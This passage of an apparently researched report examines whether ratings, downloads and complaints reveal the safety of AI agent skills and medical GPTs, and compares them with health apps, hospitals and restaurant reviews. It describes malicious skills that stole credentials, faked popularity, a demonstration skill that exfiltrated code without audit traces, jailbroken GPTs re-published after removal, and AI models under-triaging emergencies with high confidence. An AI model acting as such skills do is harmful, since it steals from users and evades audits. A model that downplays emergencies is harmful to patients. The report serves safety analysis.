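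That test treats the skills as independent, but they are not entirely so because some publishers list many. The result also depends on which skills the researchers included. ClawHub's overall threat rate was 6.3 per cent when they had covered 862 of its skills and fell to 3.6 per cent when they added more. Still, download counts on ClawHub at the time seem to have given users some indication of the risk that a skill was malicious.

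This can happen even if users don't recognise the malicious skills. Attackers often publish in bulk, and most of what they publish never becomes popular, so threats are concentrated in the lowest band. Marketplaces may also remove malicious skills faster when many people have downloaded them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, faced a similar problem with an earlier collection. They had to exclude 7,353 skills, 17.3 per cent of the total, because the code was no longer online, and they warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among those excluded.

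The lower rate on ClawHub is helpful to an individual user but not very reassuring. Someone who installs 20 skills from the lowest band has about a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one that the researchers would flag, compared with about 33 per cent for 20 skills from the highest band.

A marketplace also has to consider how many people each malicious skill reaches. If skills in the lowest band had 100 downloads each and those in the highest band had 10,000, then for every 1,000 skills in each band, the 46 flagged in the lowest would account for 4,600 downloads and the 20 flagged in the highest for 200,000. Malicious skills in the highest band would therefore do far more damage in total, even though a smaller share of the skills there are malicious.

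Popular skills can also do more on a user's computer. Pandey and colleagues separately measured risk, meaning the harm a skill's powers could allow even if its author has good intentions. A skill that can run commands and read passwords is riskier than one that only gives advice on writing style. The share of skills with at least moderate risk rose with popularity, from 35.5 to 42.6 per cent on SkillsMP and from 62.4 to 69.6 per cent on ClawHub. So a popular ClawHub skill is less likely to be malicious, but more likely to be able to do serious harm if it contains a mistake or an attacker takes it over.

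All these figures should be treated as approximate. About a third of the flagged skills were hacking tools that their authors had published openly, which security professionals may use legitimately. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 16 per cent of the verdicts changed. They had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, and most of them work for Metano Labs, which owns the scanner. However, they read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had classified as harmless and found no missed threats. By the rule of three, at most about 2.1 per cent of such skills are likely to be malicious.

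The researchers excluded the most popular skills from the study because other people were already scrutinising them, and unused skills because those put nobody at risk. However, most people see the most popular skills first, and attackers have managed to get malicious skills among them.

### Faked downloads and ratings

In early 2026, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, the main marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiles security firms' reports on the campaign. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which was responsible for 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

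The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones. They used automated accounts to download their own skills in large numbers and leave positive reviews, which pushed the malicious skills above legitimate ones in the marketplace's listings. One reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious. ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old, so publishing them took almost no effort.

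Li and colleagues point out that when users cannot verify who made a skill, popularity is their only remaining sign of quality. Attackers can fake popularity, which limits how far anyone can rely on the ClawHub figures above. Downloads may have been a useful guide in August 2026, but the more users depend on them, the more an attacker gains by inflating them.

On the GPT Store, OpenAI lists 16 leading GPTs in each category, all with more than 100,000 conversations, and Zhang and colleagues observe that this attracts still more people to them. An application that gets onto this list through fake popularity will soon have many genuine conversations too, and people won't be able to tell from the final count that its early popularity was fake.

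Medical GPTs would be easy to promote in this way because they have so few conversations and ratings. A GPT with 200 conversations is in the top 15 per cent of medical GPTs, and a builder could have that many alone. If a GPT had eight honest ratings averaging 3 stars, 20 fake five-star ratings would raise its average to 4.4, about the same as a typical medical GPT. Ogundoyin and colleagues warn that developers could inflate conversation counts with automated tools, but they do not report catching anyone doing so.

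Removing fake reviews would not make the remaining ones a reliable guide to safety, because a malicious application can earn honest praise. According to Li and colleagues, Cisco's security researchers found that the most popular community skill on one major marketplace was stealing users' login details while doing the job it advertised, so its users had reason to be satisfied. In another case, the security firm Mitiga published a skill as a demonstration, presented it as a software-testing tool and inflated its download count and reputation score. The skill copied a developer's entire codebase in four interactions and left no trace in the audit log, so the developer would have had no apparent reason to complain.

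An application can also become popular before anyone checks whether it is safe. In July 2026, a malicious skill that steals passwords reached more than 1.7 million installations on another marketplace, skills.sh, before it was stopped in early August. The count does not equal the number of victims, because some of the targets were automated servers and some of the installations may have been fake. Li and colleagues classify the campaign as one that manipulated rankings. Still, anyone who took the count on the skill's page as a sign of safety would have been misled into installing it.

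## What older rating systems show

It is still unclear whether star ratings could ever indicate how safe GPTs are, because GPTs have few ratings and researchers have tested few of their answers. Older rating systems offer a better test because they have far more ratings, and independent experts have often measured the quality of the things being rated. Star ratings of health apps carry almost no information about clinical quality. Star ratings of consumer goods carry a little information about quality, and patients' ratings of hospitals carry somewhat more. Written reviews have been more informative still, but only when someone searched them for signs of harm.

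### A popular app that missed high blood pressure

Instant Blood Pressure was an iPhone app that was supposed to measure blood pressure without a cuff. The user put a finger over the phone's camera and held its microphone against their chest. *User experience of instant blood pressure* (Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports that people downloaded the app more than 148,000 times between June 2014 and July 2015, and that it spent 156 days among the 50 most downloaded iPhone apps. Its latest version averaged 4.0 stars. But when the researchers compared it with a validated monitor, it missed 78 per cent of the readings high enough to count as hypertension.

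To find out why people liked it, the team asked 81 patients to guess their blood pressure, use the app and fill in a survey before they saw the monitor's results. Three quarters enjoyed using the app and 52 per cent thought it was accurate. The researchers then grouped people by whether their first reading was more than 10 points below their guess, within 10 points of it, or more than 10 points above it. The three groups had similar views of the app's accuracy, but those with unexpectedly high readings enjoyed it less than those whose readings matched their guesses.

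People did not enjoy the app more when its reading was lower than they had guessed than when it matched their guess. The app may therefore have pleased people mainly by not showing them bad news, and those who needed to see bad news were the most likely to miss it. This is a plausible explanation for the 4.0 stars, but the survey doesn't prove it. The participants used the app once, did not pay for it and did not rate it in the store. The analysis also left out 17 people who got no reading from the app, a fault they would surely have noticed.

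The app left the store in July 2015 for unclear reasons. After the accuracy test was published, the US Federal Trade Commission took legal action against the app's maker, AuraLife, over false or unsubstantiated claims. The company settled for about $600,000 but did not have the money to pay.

### Stars against expert scores for health apps

One bad app could be an exception, but *Don't judge a book or health app by its cover* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2024) compared star ratings with expert assessments of 881 Android health apps. The assessments came from ORCHA, a British company that works with much of the National Health Service. At least two trained reviewers had answered about 300 questions on each app. Their assessments should be much more reliable than the single clinical question that Ogundoyin and colleagues put to each medical GPT.

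de Chantal, Chagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of User-Expert Gaps in Health App Ratings and Implications for Practice*, used 1,233 app listings from a library run by the Canadian company Therappx. Its assessments include elements of the Mobile App Rating Scale, a standard questionnaire for judging the quality of health apps.

| What the experts scored | Correlation with stars, ORCHA | Correlation with stars, Therappx |
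|---|---|---|
| Usability or user experience | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Clinical quality or assurance | −0.043 | −0.002 |
| Privacy or data rights | −0.020 | 0.09 |
| Supporting evidence | – | −0.06 |

None of these correlations would help anyone choose an app. The ORCHA sample is large enough that a true correlation above about 0.03 between stars and clinical assurance is unlikely. Download counts were no more useful, with correlations between −0.081 and 0.088. Hyzy and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no significant correlation between stars and scores on the Mobile App Rating Scale itself.

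Stars hardly followed even the experts' usability scores (top row), although anyone can tell whether an app is awkward to use. An inability to see clinical faults would not explain that result. Users and experts may mean different things by usability. Stars may also be too tightly bunched to distinguish one app from another, since 608 of the 881 apps averaged at least 4.

de Chantal and colleagues split the apps into four groups by number of reviews. Even in the most-reviewed group, stars and overall expert ratings correlated at only 0.14 on Android and 0.06 on iPhones, so a shortage of reviews is not the main problem. Each figure is based on roughly 150 listings, and the true correlation on Android could be as high as 0.3. The researchers note that users and experts roughly agreed on about 80 per cent of apps, but they counted only large gaps as disagreement. By their criteria, about 75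 per cent of apps would count as agreement even if the two ratings were unrelated and normally distributed.

Some apps' star ratings differed sharply from their expert rankings. The Android app for the Dexcom G6, a glucose sensor for people with diabetes, had 2.38 stars from 6,000 reviews, although experts ranked it well above average. Blood Pressure Tracker+ had 4.70 stars on the iPhone, but experts ranked it below average. Perhaps people who depend on a glucose sensor all day notice every lost connection, while people who use a blood pressure diary rarely have a reason to complain.

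Both companies had staff among the researchers and had an interest in the result, because they offer expert assessments as an alternative to star ratings. Their scores include factors such as privacy policies and supporting evidence but don't count injuries. A low score may mean only that an app is unproven, so it doesn't show that the app is dangerous.

In 2016, a team led by Karandeep Singh and David Bates assessed 137 health apps for patients with serious needs. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Research of mHealth Apps Reveals Significant Gaps in Quality*, most of the apps did not respond appropriately when someone entered potentially dangerous health information. In Michigan Medicine's *Few Mobile Health Apps Help the Patients Who Need Them Most*, Singh gives the example of a blood pressure of 250 uploaded at 3 a.m., which ought to get prompt attention. Most users never enter a reading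 like that, so they can rate the app for years without discovering the fault.

The team also concluded that store ratings were a very poor guide to whether a physician would recommend an app. However, it had selected apps that users rated highly or experts recommended, and leaving out most badly rated apps makes any correlation harder to see.

### App permissions: a risk that users could see

Users of Android, Facebook and the Chrome browser could see the risk before installing an app, because its permissions listed what it requested access to, such as their location or contacts. If users disliked intrusive apps and rated them accordingly, apps that requested more access would have scored lower.

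*Is this App Safe?* (Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan, 2012) compared popularity and ratings with the permissions requested by 1,860 Android apps, 5,943 Chrome extensions and 27,029 Facebook apps. On all three platforms, popular apps requested more permissions. Higher-rated apps did not request fewer, and if anything requested slightly more.

The researchers adjusted each app's rating by subtracting 3 from its average and multiplying the result by the logarithm of its number of ratings. An app with 4.0 stars from 10,000 people therefore scores higher than one with 4.5 stars from 100. This sensibly discounts averages based on a few ratings, but it also mixes approval with popularity. Popular apps tend to have more features and so need more permissions, which could explain the weak positive relationship. Even so, the results show little sign that users marked intrusive apps down.

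The number of ratings gave some indication of which apps were imitators. About 1 per cent of apps had names very similar to those of popular ones, and these lookalikes requested more permissions than the average app. Their average star ratings were no different from those of the apps they resembled, but they scored lower on the adjusted rating, which takes the number of ratings into account. The installation screen did not always show the number of ratings.

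A permission request doesn't prove bad intent, since a navigation app, for example, needs its user's location. Chia and colleagues also did not examine any code, so their study is better evidence about what people rate than about which apps were dangerous. It suggests that a visible risk may not affect ratings if users don't mind it or have stopped reading the warnings.

### Stars against laboratory tests of consumer goods

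Ratings of consumer goods can be checked more reliably, because testing organisations can crash a car seat or set off a smoke alarm. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. There were 344,157 ratings, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*, or about 270 per product.

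When two products were compared, the one with more stars had the better test score 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). If both sets of scores were normally distributed, 57 per cent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.2, which is weak but stronger than almost all those in the health app studies. When the products were more than one star apart, the figure rose to about 65 per cent. Such a gap is rare among rated medical GPTs, because nearly all score between 4 and 5.

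Ratings also matched test scores more closely for products with many ratings. In Money's *How to Spot Fake Online Reviews*, de Langhe suggests ignoring averages from small samples and looking for about 100 ratings when two products have similar scores. But de Langhe and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the average and trusted it just as much when it came from too few ratings.

Several marketing researchers objected to these conclusions in the same issue of the *Journal of Consumer Research*. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, considered the low correlation unsurprising, partly because consumers differ in what they want and how they use ratings. They added that buyers consult several sources and make better decisions when those sources don't duplicate each other. Simonson argued in *Imperfect Progress* that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates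 of quality, and that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Star wars*, replied that objective performance matters and that people trust average ratings much more than they should. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, later replicated the poor match with Consumer Reports.

The critics have a good point about headphones, where comfort and looks are part of what people are buying, but their argument is weaker for safety. A second source helps only if it contains information about the question, and parents who have never had a crash can't know how well a car seat protects a child in one. TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* gives the example of a $300 car seat that scored significantly lower for crash protection than a $50 one. Parents can tell each other whether the straps are fiddly,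 but they need laboratory tests to judge crash protection.

Price also affects star ratings, although researchers disagree about how. de Langhe and colleagues found that expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their test scores justified. CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) describes six more recent studies in which people judged expensive products more harshly because they expected more for their money. If the newer result applies to GPTs, which cost nothing extra to try, users may be giving high scores partly because they expected little.

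### Doctors and hospitals

Patients' ratings of individual doctors have been a poor guide to performance. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality* (Daskivich, Houman and colleagues, 2018) compared 78 specialists' ratings on five websites with measures such as readmissions, length of stay and cost, and with reviews by other doctors and by administrators. It found no strong correlation with any of these. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality*, between 5 and 32 per cent of the specialists in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the website, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

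The bottom quarter contained only about 19 specialists, so those percentages correspond to between one and six people. A correlation of 0.2, like the one for consumer goods, could also easily go undetected in a study of 78 doctors. But ratings on the five websites largely agreed, so they were not just noise. Daskivich and colleagues think they all measure something unrelated to performance. That may be patients' views of punctuality and staff, which accounted for most of the variation in another study of doctors' ratings, summarised in *Social Media and Rating Sites as Tools to Understanding Quality of Care*.

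*The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) made a much larger comparison, using 223,715 reviews of 41,104 doctors in ten American cities. Other doctors had picked 1,142 of them as the best. Overall, patients rated these doctors no differently from the rest, although ratings did differ in four specialties, including family medicine and paediatrics. The average doctor had only five or six reviews, so luck would have affected many of the scores.

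Ratings of whole hospitals have been more informative. Imperial College London's *Patients’ online hospital reviews reflect data on hospital outcomes* (2012) describes a study led by Felix Greaves that used 10,274 ratings of England's acute hospital trusts from a public website. The best-rated quarter of hospitals had death rates 5 per cent lower than the worst-rated quarter, and readmission rates 11 per cent lower. The quarter rated best for cleanliness had 42 per cent fewer infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, than the quarter rated worst.

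For a patient choosing a hospital, the difference in deaths is small. If 40 in every 1,000 patients died at the worst-rated hospitals, 38 would die at the best-rated ones. Greaves warned that a hospital can have good ratings and a high death rate. The MRSA result is more impressive, and it suggests how patients can provide information about a danger they cannot see. Patients notice dirty floors and overflowing bins, and a hospital that neglects cleaning may also neglect infection control.

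Medical GPTs probably give patients no clue to safety as useful as a clean hospital ward. OpenAI's model produces the writing, so a GPT can write well even if its builder has never checked its dosing advice.

Hospitals also collect ratings from many people, each of whom has met several staff. Greaves and colleagues found only a weak association between ratings and clinical quality in family practices, which are much smaller. Asking patients directly may also help, because surveys approach patients who would never have thought of posting a review. *Relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality* used standard patient surveys from 927 American hospitals and found that overall ratings were related to technical performance in surgery and every medical condition studied. The lowest correlation was 0.15.

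### Searching reviews for signs of harm

Reading what people wrote gives the best results. While investigating an outbreak of stomach illness linked to a restaurant, New York City's health department noticed that diners had written about their illness on the review site Yelp but had not told the department. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014) describes the nine-month trial that followed.

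Software scanned about 294,000 restaurant reviews for words such as "vomit" and "food poisoning", and for signs that several people had fallen ill at least ten hours after eating. It flagged 893 reviews, about 23 a week, for an epidemiologist to read, and 499 of them described a probable case of food poisoning. Many of the others were false alarms, such as a review in which the diner said they had not been sick.

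| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews scanned | About 294,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 893 |
| Consistent with food poisoning | 499 |
| Recent, or possibly recent | 468 |
| Selected for further investigation | 129 |
| Reviewers interviewed | 27 |
| Unreported outbreaks found | 3 |

Only 15 of the 468 recent illnesses, or 3 per cent, had also been reported to the city's official complaints service. The three outbreaks made 16 people ill. The likely causes were a house salad, a seafood cannelloni, and macaroni and cheese spring rolls. Inspections found several violations at each restaurant, including live cockroaches at one.

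A restaurant's star average can't reveal rare reports of illness, because a few very low ratings barely move it. But if three of its 200 reviewers mention vomiting, searching the reviews for that word will find all three.

The search was laborious and probably missed a lot. The department had to message reviewers through Yelp and wait for them to log in, so it reached them a median of eight days after the review. Only 27 of the 129 reviewers it wanted to interview completed a call. Laboratory tests never identified the germs responsible. The criteria also excluded most cases in which only one person fell ill. That is reasonable when looking for outbreaks, but it would be a poor rule for medical advice because users usually ask alone.

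Other researchers have applied the same idea to packaged food. *Foodborne Event Detection Based on Social Media Mining*, a systematic review, includes a 2019 study in which Maharana and colleagues used Amazon reviews and American recall records to develop a way of identifying unsafe foods early. Another approach is to ask for the relevant details from the start. On Iwaspoisoned.com, described in *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance*, people fill in a form with what they ate, when their symptoms began and how many others were affected, and human curators check each report.

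Someone also has to be able to act on the results. *Developing Causality and Severity Assessment Frameworks for Food Safety Signals*, a report based on data from an Indian suburb, warns that sending regulators every complaint a program finds adds noise and hinders their work. It also says that regulators in India seldom respond to food safety complaints, so New York's method would have less effect there.

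### When ratings are informative

| Rating system | Ratings per item | Could raters see the fault? | Was the feedback informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health apps | From a few to hundreds of thousands | Rarely | Hardly at all |
| Individual doctors | Often about five | Rarely | Little, if at all |
| Consumer goods | About 270 on average | Sometimes | Slightly |
| Hospitals | Dozens | Partly, through cleanliness | Somewhat |
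| Restaurants, with reviews searched for illness | One detailed review can be enough | Yes, usually within days | Yes |

Having many raters makes an average rating more precise, but it helps with safety only if the raters can see the fault or something closely connected with it. If a million people cannot tell that an app's blood pressure readings are wrong, their average rating will measure only how much they like the app. Raters must also care enough about a fault to mention it, and users of intrusive apps apparently did not.

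Written reviews can make up for a small number of raters. Each of New York's three outbreaks was discovered through an interview with one reviewer, who could say what the group had eaten and when they fell ill. A one-star rating does not include those details. But text is useful only if somebody looks for the rare comment about harm among thousands about slow service and checks whether it is true.

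Medical GPTs had roughly 149,000 ratings in January 2026. If each had come with a comment, and the comments had mentioned injuries as often as the Yelp reviews mentioned food poisoning, a text search would have found about 250 cases to investigate. That estimate is optimistic because people recognise vomiting much more easily than a wrong dose, but the comments would still be a better starting point for an investigation than star ratings alone.

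The GPT Store sends written comments privately to builders, so outside researchers cannot search them. A builder can also do much less to follow up on a worrying comment than New York's epidemiologists, who could interview a diner and inspect the kitchen.

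## Why waiting for complaints fails in clinical use

Under passive moderation, a platform leaves an application listed until users' ratings or reports prompt a review. OpenAI can remove a GPT from its store even if the builder ignores a complaint. Waiting for complaints may be good enough for a GPT that suggests recipes. With medical advice, hundreds of people can receive harmful answers before the first complaint arrives, and some of the injuries will be permanent.

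### From a report to a removal

Suppose a medical GPT tells a woman having a severe asthma attack to see her doctor in the next day or two. She ends up in intensive care, learns from a nurse that she should have gone to hospital at once, and decides to report the GPT.

Reporting unsafe apps one at a time is hard when there are hundreds. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work with requests that invited them to break OpenAI's policies. None of the GPTs was medical. The researchers found that 459 of them (58.7 per cent) gave at least one reply that broke the rules, and emailed the evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, the company expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unworkable on that scale. Publishing GPTs can be much quicker. Shen, Shen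 and colleagues, in *GPTRACKER*, describe a builder who created 97 in four hours, all meant to help AI-written text get past detection software.

OpenAI then has to decide which reports to look at first. The woman's report may arrive among complaints about copied GPTs, offensive names and broken features. If she wrote only "bad advice", OpenAI may take her for one more dissatisfied customer. OpenAI's announcement of the store doesn't say how quickly the company will deal with a report.

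Next, a reviewer judges whether the GPT broke OpenAI's policies, rather than whether its answer was wrong. This makes it easy to catch a GPT that advertises itself as a personal doctor, but one that calls itself an educational guide and misjudges an asthma attack may not have broken any clear rule. Shen and colleagues left health advice out of their count of rule-breaking GPTs because OpenAI's guidelines on it had become unclear.

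Reviewers may also disagree. Three members of Rodriguez's team independently assessed a sample of replies. Their agreement was high for direct requests (0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only 0.13 for requests disguised as fiction or role play. The team warned that judging medical GPTs would require medical experts.

Even a well-documented report may not lead to a removal. Two weeks after OpenAI replied to Rodriguez and colleagues, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone, though they do not say how many they reported. Shen and colleagues had far more success. Of the 1,804 GPTs they reported on 11 September 2024, 1,316 (73 per cent) had disappeared by 25 September.

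The difference may be in how easily OpenAI could check the evidence. The problem with Shen and colleagues' GPTs was visible in their names, descriptions or suggested opening questions, so a reviewer could confirm it by reading the listing. Many of the violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found appeared only in conversation, and most came from the underlying model. When the team sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4, they reached the same verdict for 93 per cent of the GPTs they could compare. Taking down one such GPT does little good if similar GPTs and ChatGPT itself behave the same way. The asthma advice is a similar case, because the listing could look respectable.

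A removal may not last either. Shen and colleagues found five builders who had re-created GPTs after OpenAI took them down. One GPT with "JAILBROKEN" in its title disappeared around 31 July 2024, and on 3 August its builder published a near-copy without that word in the title. The researchers recommended that OpenAI publish regular safety reports on the store. With figures on complaints, waiting times and removals, outsiders could see where complaints are held up.

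### What stayed in the store

Many of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported had been live for months, during which users could have reported them. The team collected 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024 and identified 2,051 (0.27 per cent) that openly advertised a forbidden use, such as fraud or malware. About 68 per cent of these had no reviews. The others had lower ratings on average than ordinary GPTs, possibly because users were warning each other. But Shen and colleagues suggest that the two lowest-rated groups, for pornography and privacy violations, may have faced tighter safeguards. If so, users may have marked them down for refusing to do what they advertised.

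The 0.27 per cent figure leaves out GPTs whose purpose was hidden. In a separate scan, the team found 446 GPTs linked to websites that security firms had flagged as malicious. Most of these GPTs were disguised as legitimate services.

Chu, Modi and colleagues searched the store in September 2024 and found 1,055 health GPTs (*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, 2025). Of these, 624 used a professional title such as "doctor" or "therapist" in their name or description. One, "AI Cardiologist", offered to help detect and diagnose heart disease. None of the 1,055 appeared on the American, European or Australian lists of approved medical devices.

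Chu and colleagues accept that many of these GPTs may not need approval. Software that gives general information or drafts a doctor's notes can fall outside the rules if it is clearly not meant for diagnosis or treatment. A GPT without approval was therefore not necessarily illegal or dangerous, but patients could not rely on a device regulator having checked it first. The most popular GPT, a "non-medical" therapist, had more than 200,000 conversations, over half the total for all 1,055. In January 2026, Ogundoyin and colleagues still found suspected policy violations in about half of the most-used medical GPTs.

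### Harm before the first complaint

In the earlier example, users recognised 10 per cent of harmful answers and complained about 1 per cent of those, so the first complaint would come, on average, with the thousandth harmful answer. There is a 37 per cent chance of no complaint in the first 1,000 harmful answers, and a 5 per cent chance of none in the first 3,000.

A GPT with 10,000 conversations a month and a hazard rate of 2 per cent gives 200 harmful answers a month, so its first complaint comes after about five months and 1,000 harmful answers. If OpenAI then takes two weeks to remove it, the GPT gives about 93 more. Instant removal would prevent only those 93, less than a tenth of the total. Doubling the share of harmful answers that users recognise would prevent about 500, because the first complaint would come in half the time.

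Complaints are even less help with GPTs that few people use. If each of the 5,334 medical GPTs with about 100 conversations or fewer had given one harmful answer, users would have made about five complaints in total. If OpenAI removed the GPTs behind all five, more than 5,300 that had given a harmful answer would remain.

How long it is acceptable to wait for a complaint depends on what happens to people in the meantime. Someone whose cake collapses knows within the hour that the recipe was bad. If 90 per cent of cooks notice and 1 per cent of those complain, the first complaint comes after about 111 bad cakes. That delay is acceptable because the cooks lose only some ingredients and can bake another cake.

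Now suppose that each of the medical GPT's harmful answers is a missed emergency, and that 99 in 100 of these patients get help in time anyway while the other dies or is permanently injured. After 100 missed emergencies, an average of one person has died or been permanently injured, and there is still a 90 per cent chance that nobody has complained. After 1,000, the average is ten people. A refund or an apology cannot reverse this harm, and removing the GPT protects only its future users.

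The assumption that 1 per cent of recognised errors lead to a complaint may also be too optimistic for the most serious errors. A patient who dies cannot report the GPT, and the family may not know that the patient used it.

### How often current AI systems give dangerous advice

The 2 per cent hazard rate is invented, and there is no good measurement of the real rate for medical GPTs. The closest evidence comes from tests of general AI models and companies' own health products.

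*First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026) covers 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools. The researchers started with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and added ten variants of each. Physicians rated how harmful it would be to take or omit each possible action. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians assigned to the case rated it severe.

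Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. For an earlier version of the study, PPC Land reported 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.5 for GPT-5, all now old models.

More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A patient is unlikely to complain about a test that nobody mentioned. Patients may also welcome some errors. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, in line with medical guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with precautions, partly because she wanted to continue.

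These percentages don't estimate how often patients come to harm, and the researchers warn against reading them as real-world rates. The questions came from doctors, who supply details that patients would leave out, and the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied advice to patients in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 descriptions of medical problems, varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or having a relative play down the symptoms, and asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (the 51.6 per cent mentioned earlier), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

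The 64 answers were about just two problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so they don't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. It made no such errors in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. But it got the asthma attack wrong in 28 of 32 answers. In one of these, it did not treat the attack as an emergency, but its description of the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" would look to a patient like a careful explanation.

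The researchers also found a fault that users would almost certainly not notice. When a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the conversation. When the researchers added normal blood test results to his message, the banner never appeared. Someone who had never seen the banner would not know to report that it was missing.

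OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had designed the product for conversations in which people ask follow-up questions and add context, rather than for single answers. Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model. The company had already said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

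This objection is partly right. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the same emergencies because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. When the models had to choose a level of urgency, as in the original study, 17 per cent of their answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as ordinary patient messages and let the models reply freely, the figure rose to 50 per cent. But all the free replies judged not urgent enough still recommended care the same day, which the four-level scale ranks below an emergency. In 60 per cent of the free replies, the models also made their advice depend on something they asked the patient to check or report.

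The rate of missed emergencies therefore depends heavily on the test's format. A real conversation could be safer if the patient checks the right signs and mentions them all, but many users in Bean and colleagues' experiment left symptoms out.

Newer models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test with questions about breathing problems, in which advice on high-risk cases was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. A model's confidence rating does not warn users of these errors either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers that underestimated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in every one.

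None of these studies tested a custom GPT. A custom GPT has the faults of its underlying model, and the builder's instructions can add to them or reduce them. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4, only the custom GPT broke the rules in 34 cases, and only the base model did in 14. If medical GPTs follow the same pattern, customising a model does slightly more harm than good on average, but a builder with clinical expertise might well improve on the base model.

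### Drug safety has the same problem

Doctors and pharmacists can report suspected side effects of medicines to national agencies. They have medical training, usually know which drug the patient took and the dose, and fill in forms designed for the purpose. Even so, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported.

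At that rate, about one reaction in 17 leads to a report, compared with one harmful answer in 1,000 in the GPT example. The GPT figure is an assumption, but patients are unlikely to notice and report harm as reliably as clinicians do.

Drug regulators also don't depend on these reports alone. A company must test a new drug in trials before selling it, and reports help catch what the trials missed. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular reaction, then by the rule of three, the risk could still be one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 cases if a million people took the drug. A medical GPT can go on the store without any clinical trial, so complaints may be the first test of its advice.

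Reports about a drug are also easier to combine than reports about a GPT. An agency can add up reports about a tablet because every patient who takes it takes the same thing. But a GPT may give two patients different answers to the same question, so five complaints about it could be about one serious fault or five separate ones.

### The case for passive moderation

Passive moderation takes little effort and directs attention to the applications that people use. There are millions of GPTs, and checking each one thoroughly would mean a lot of work on GPTs that hardly anyone opens. Popular GPTs generate complaints faster. If one with a hazard rate of 2 per cent would otherwise reach 4 million conversations, removing it after 1,000 harmful answers would prevent 79,000 more, although it would be too late for the first 1,000 people.

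Users also find faults that testers did not think to look for. Shen and colleagues had to rely mainly on listings because their accounts' message limits meant that sending even one prompt to every GPT would have taken years. Users already hold millions of conversations with GPTs. Suppose a builder has tested a diabetes GPT only with American blood sugar readings. A British patient, whose meter uses a different unit, enters a normal reading of 6, and the GPT tells her that she is close to death. She will notice that something is wrong, and her report could reveal a fault that a standard set of test questions would miss.

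Reports also work well for obvious abuse. Anyone can see that a GPT is posing as a girlfriend or has an obscene name, and a reviewer can confirm it in seconds. OpenAI's response to Shen and colleagues suggests that it can remove hundreds of such GPTs once it has a good list.

Being slow to remove GPTs also protects useful ones. *First, do NOHARM* found that doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than following the advice of any of the AI systems it tested, so taking away a patient's only source of advice could increase the risk of harm. However, someone who loses a medical GPT can usually ask ordinary ChatGPT instead.

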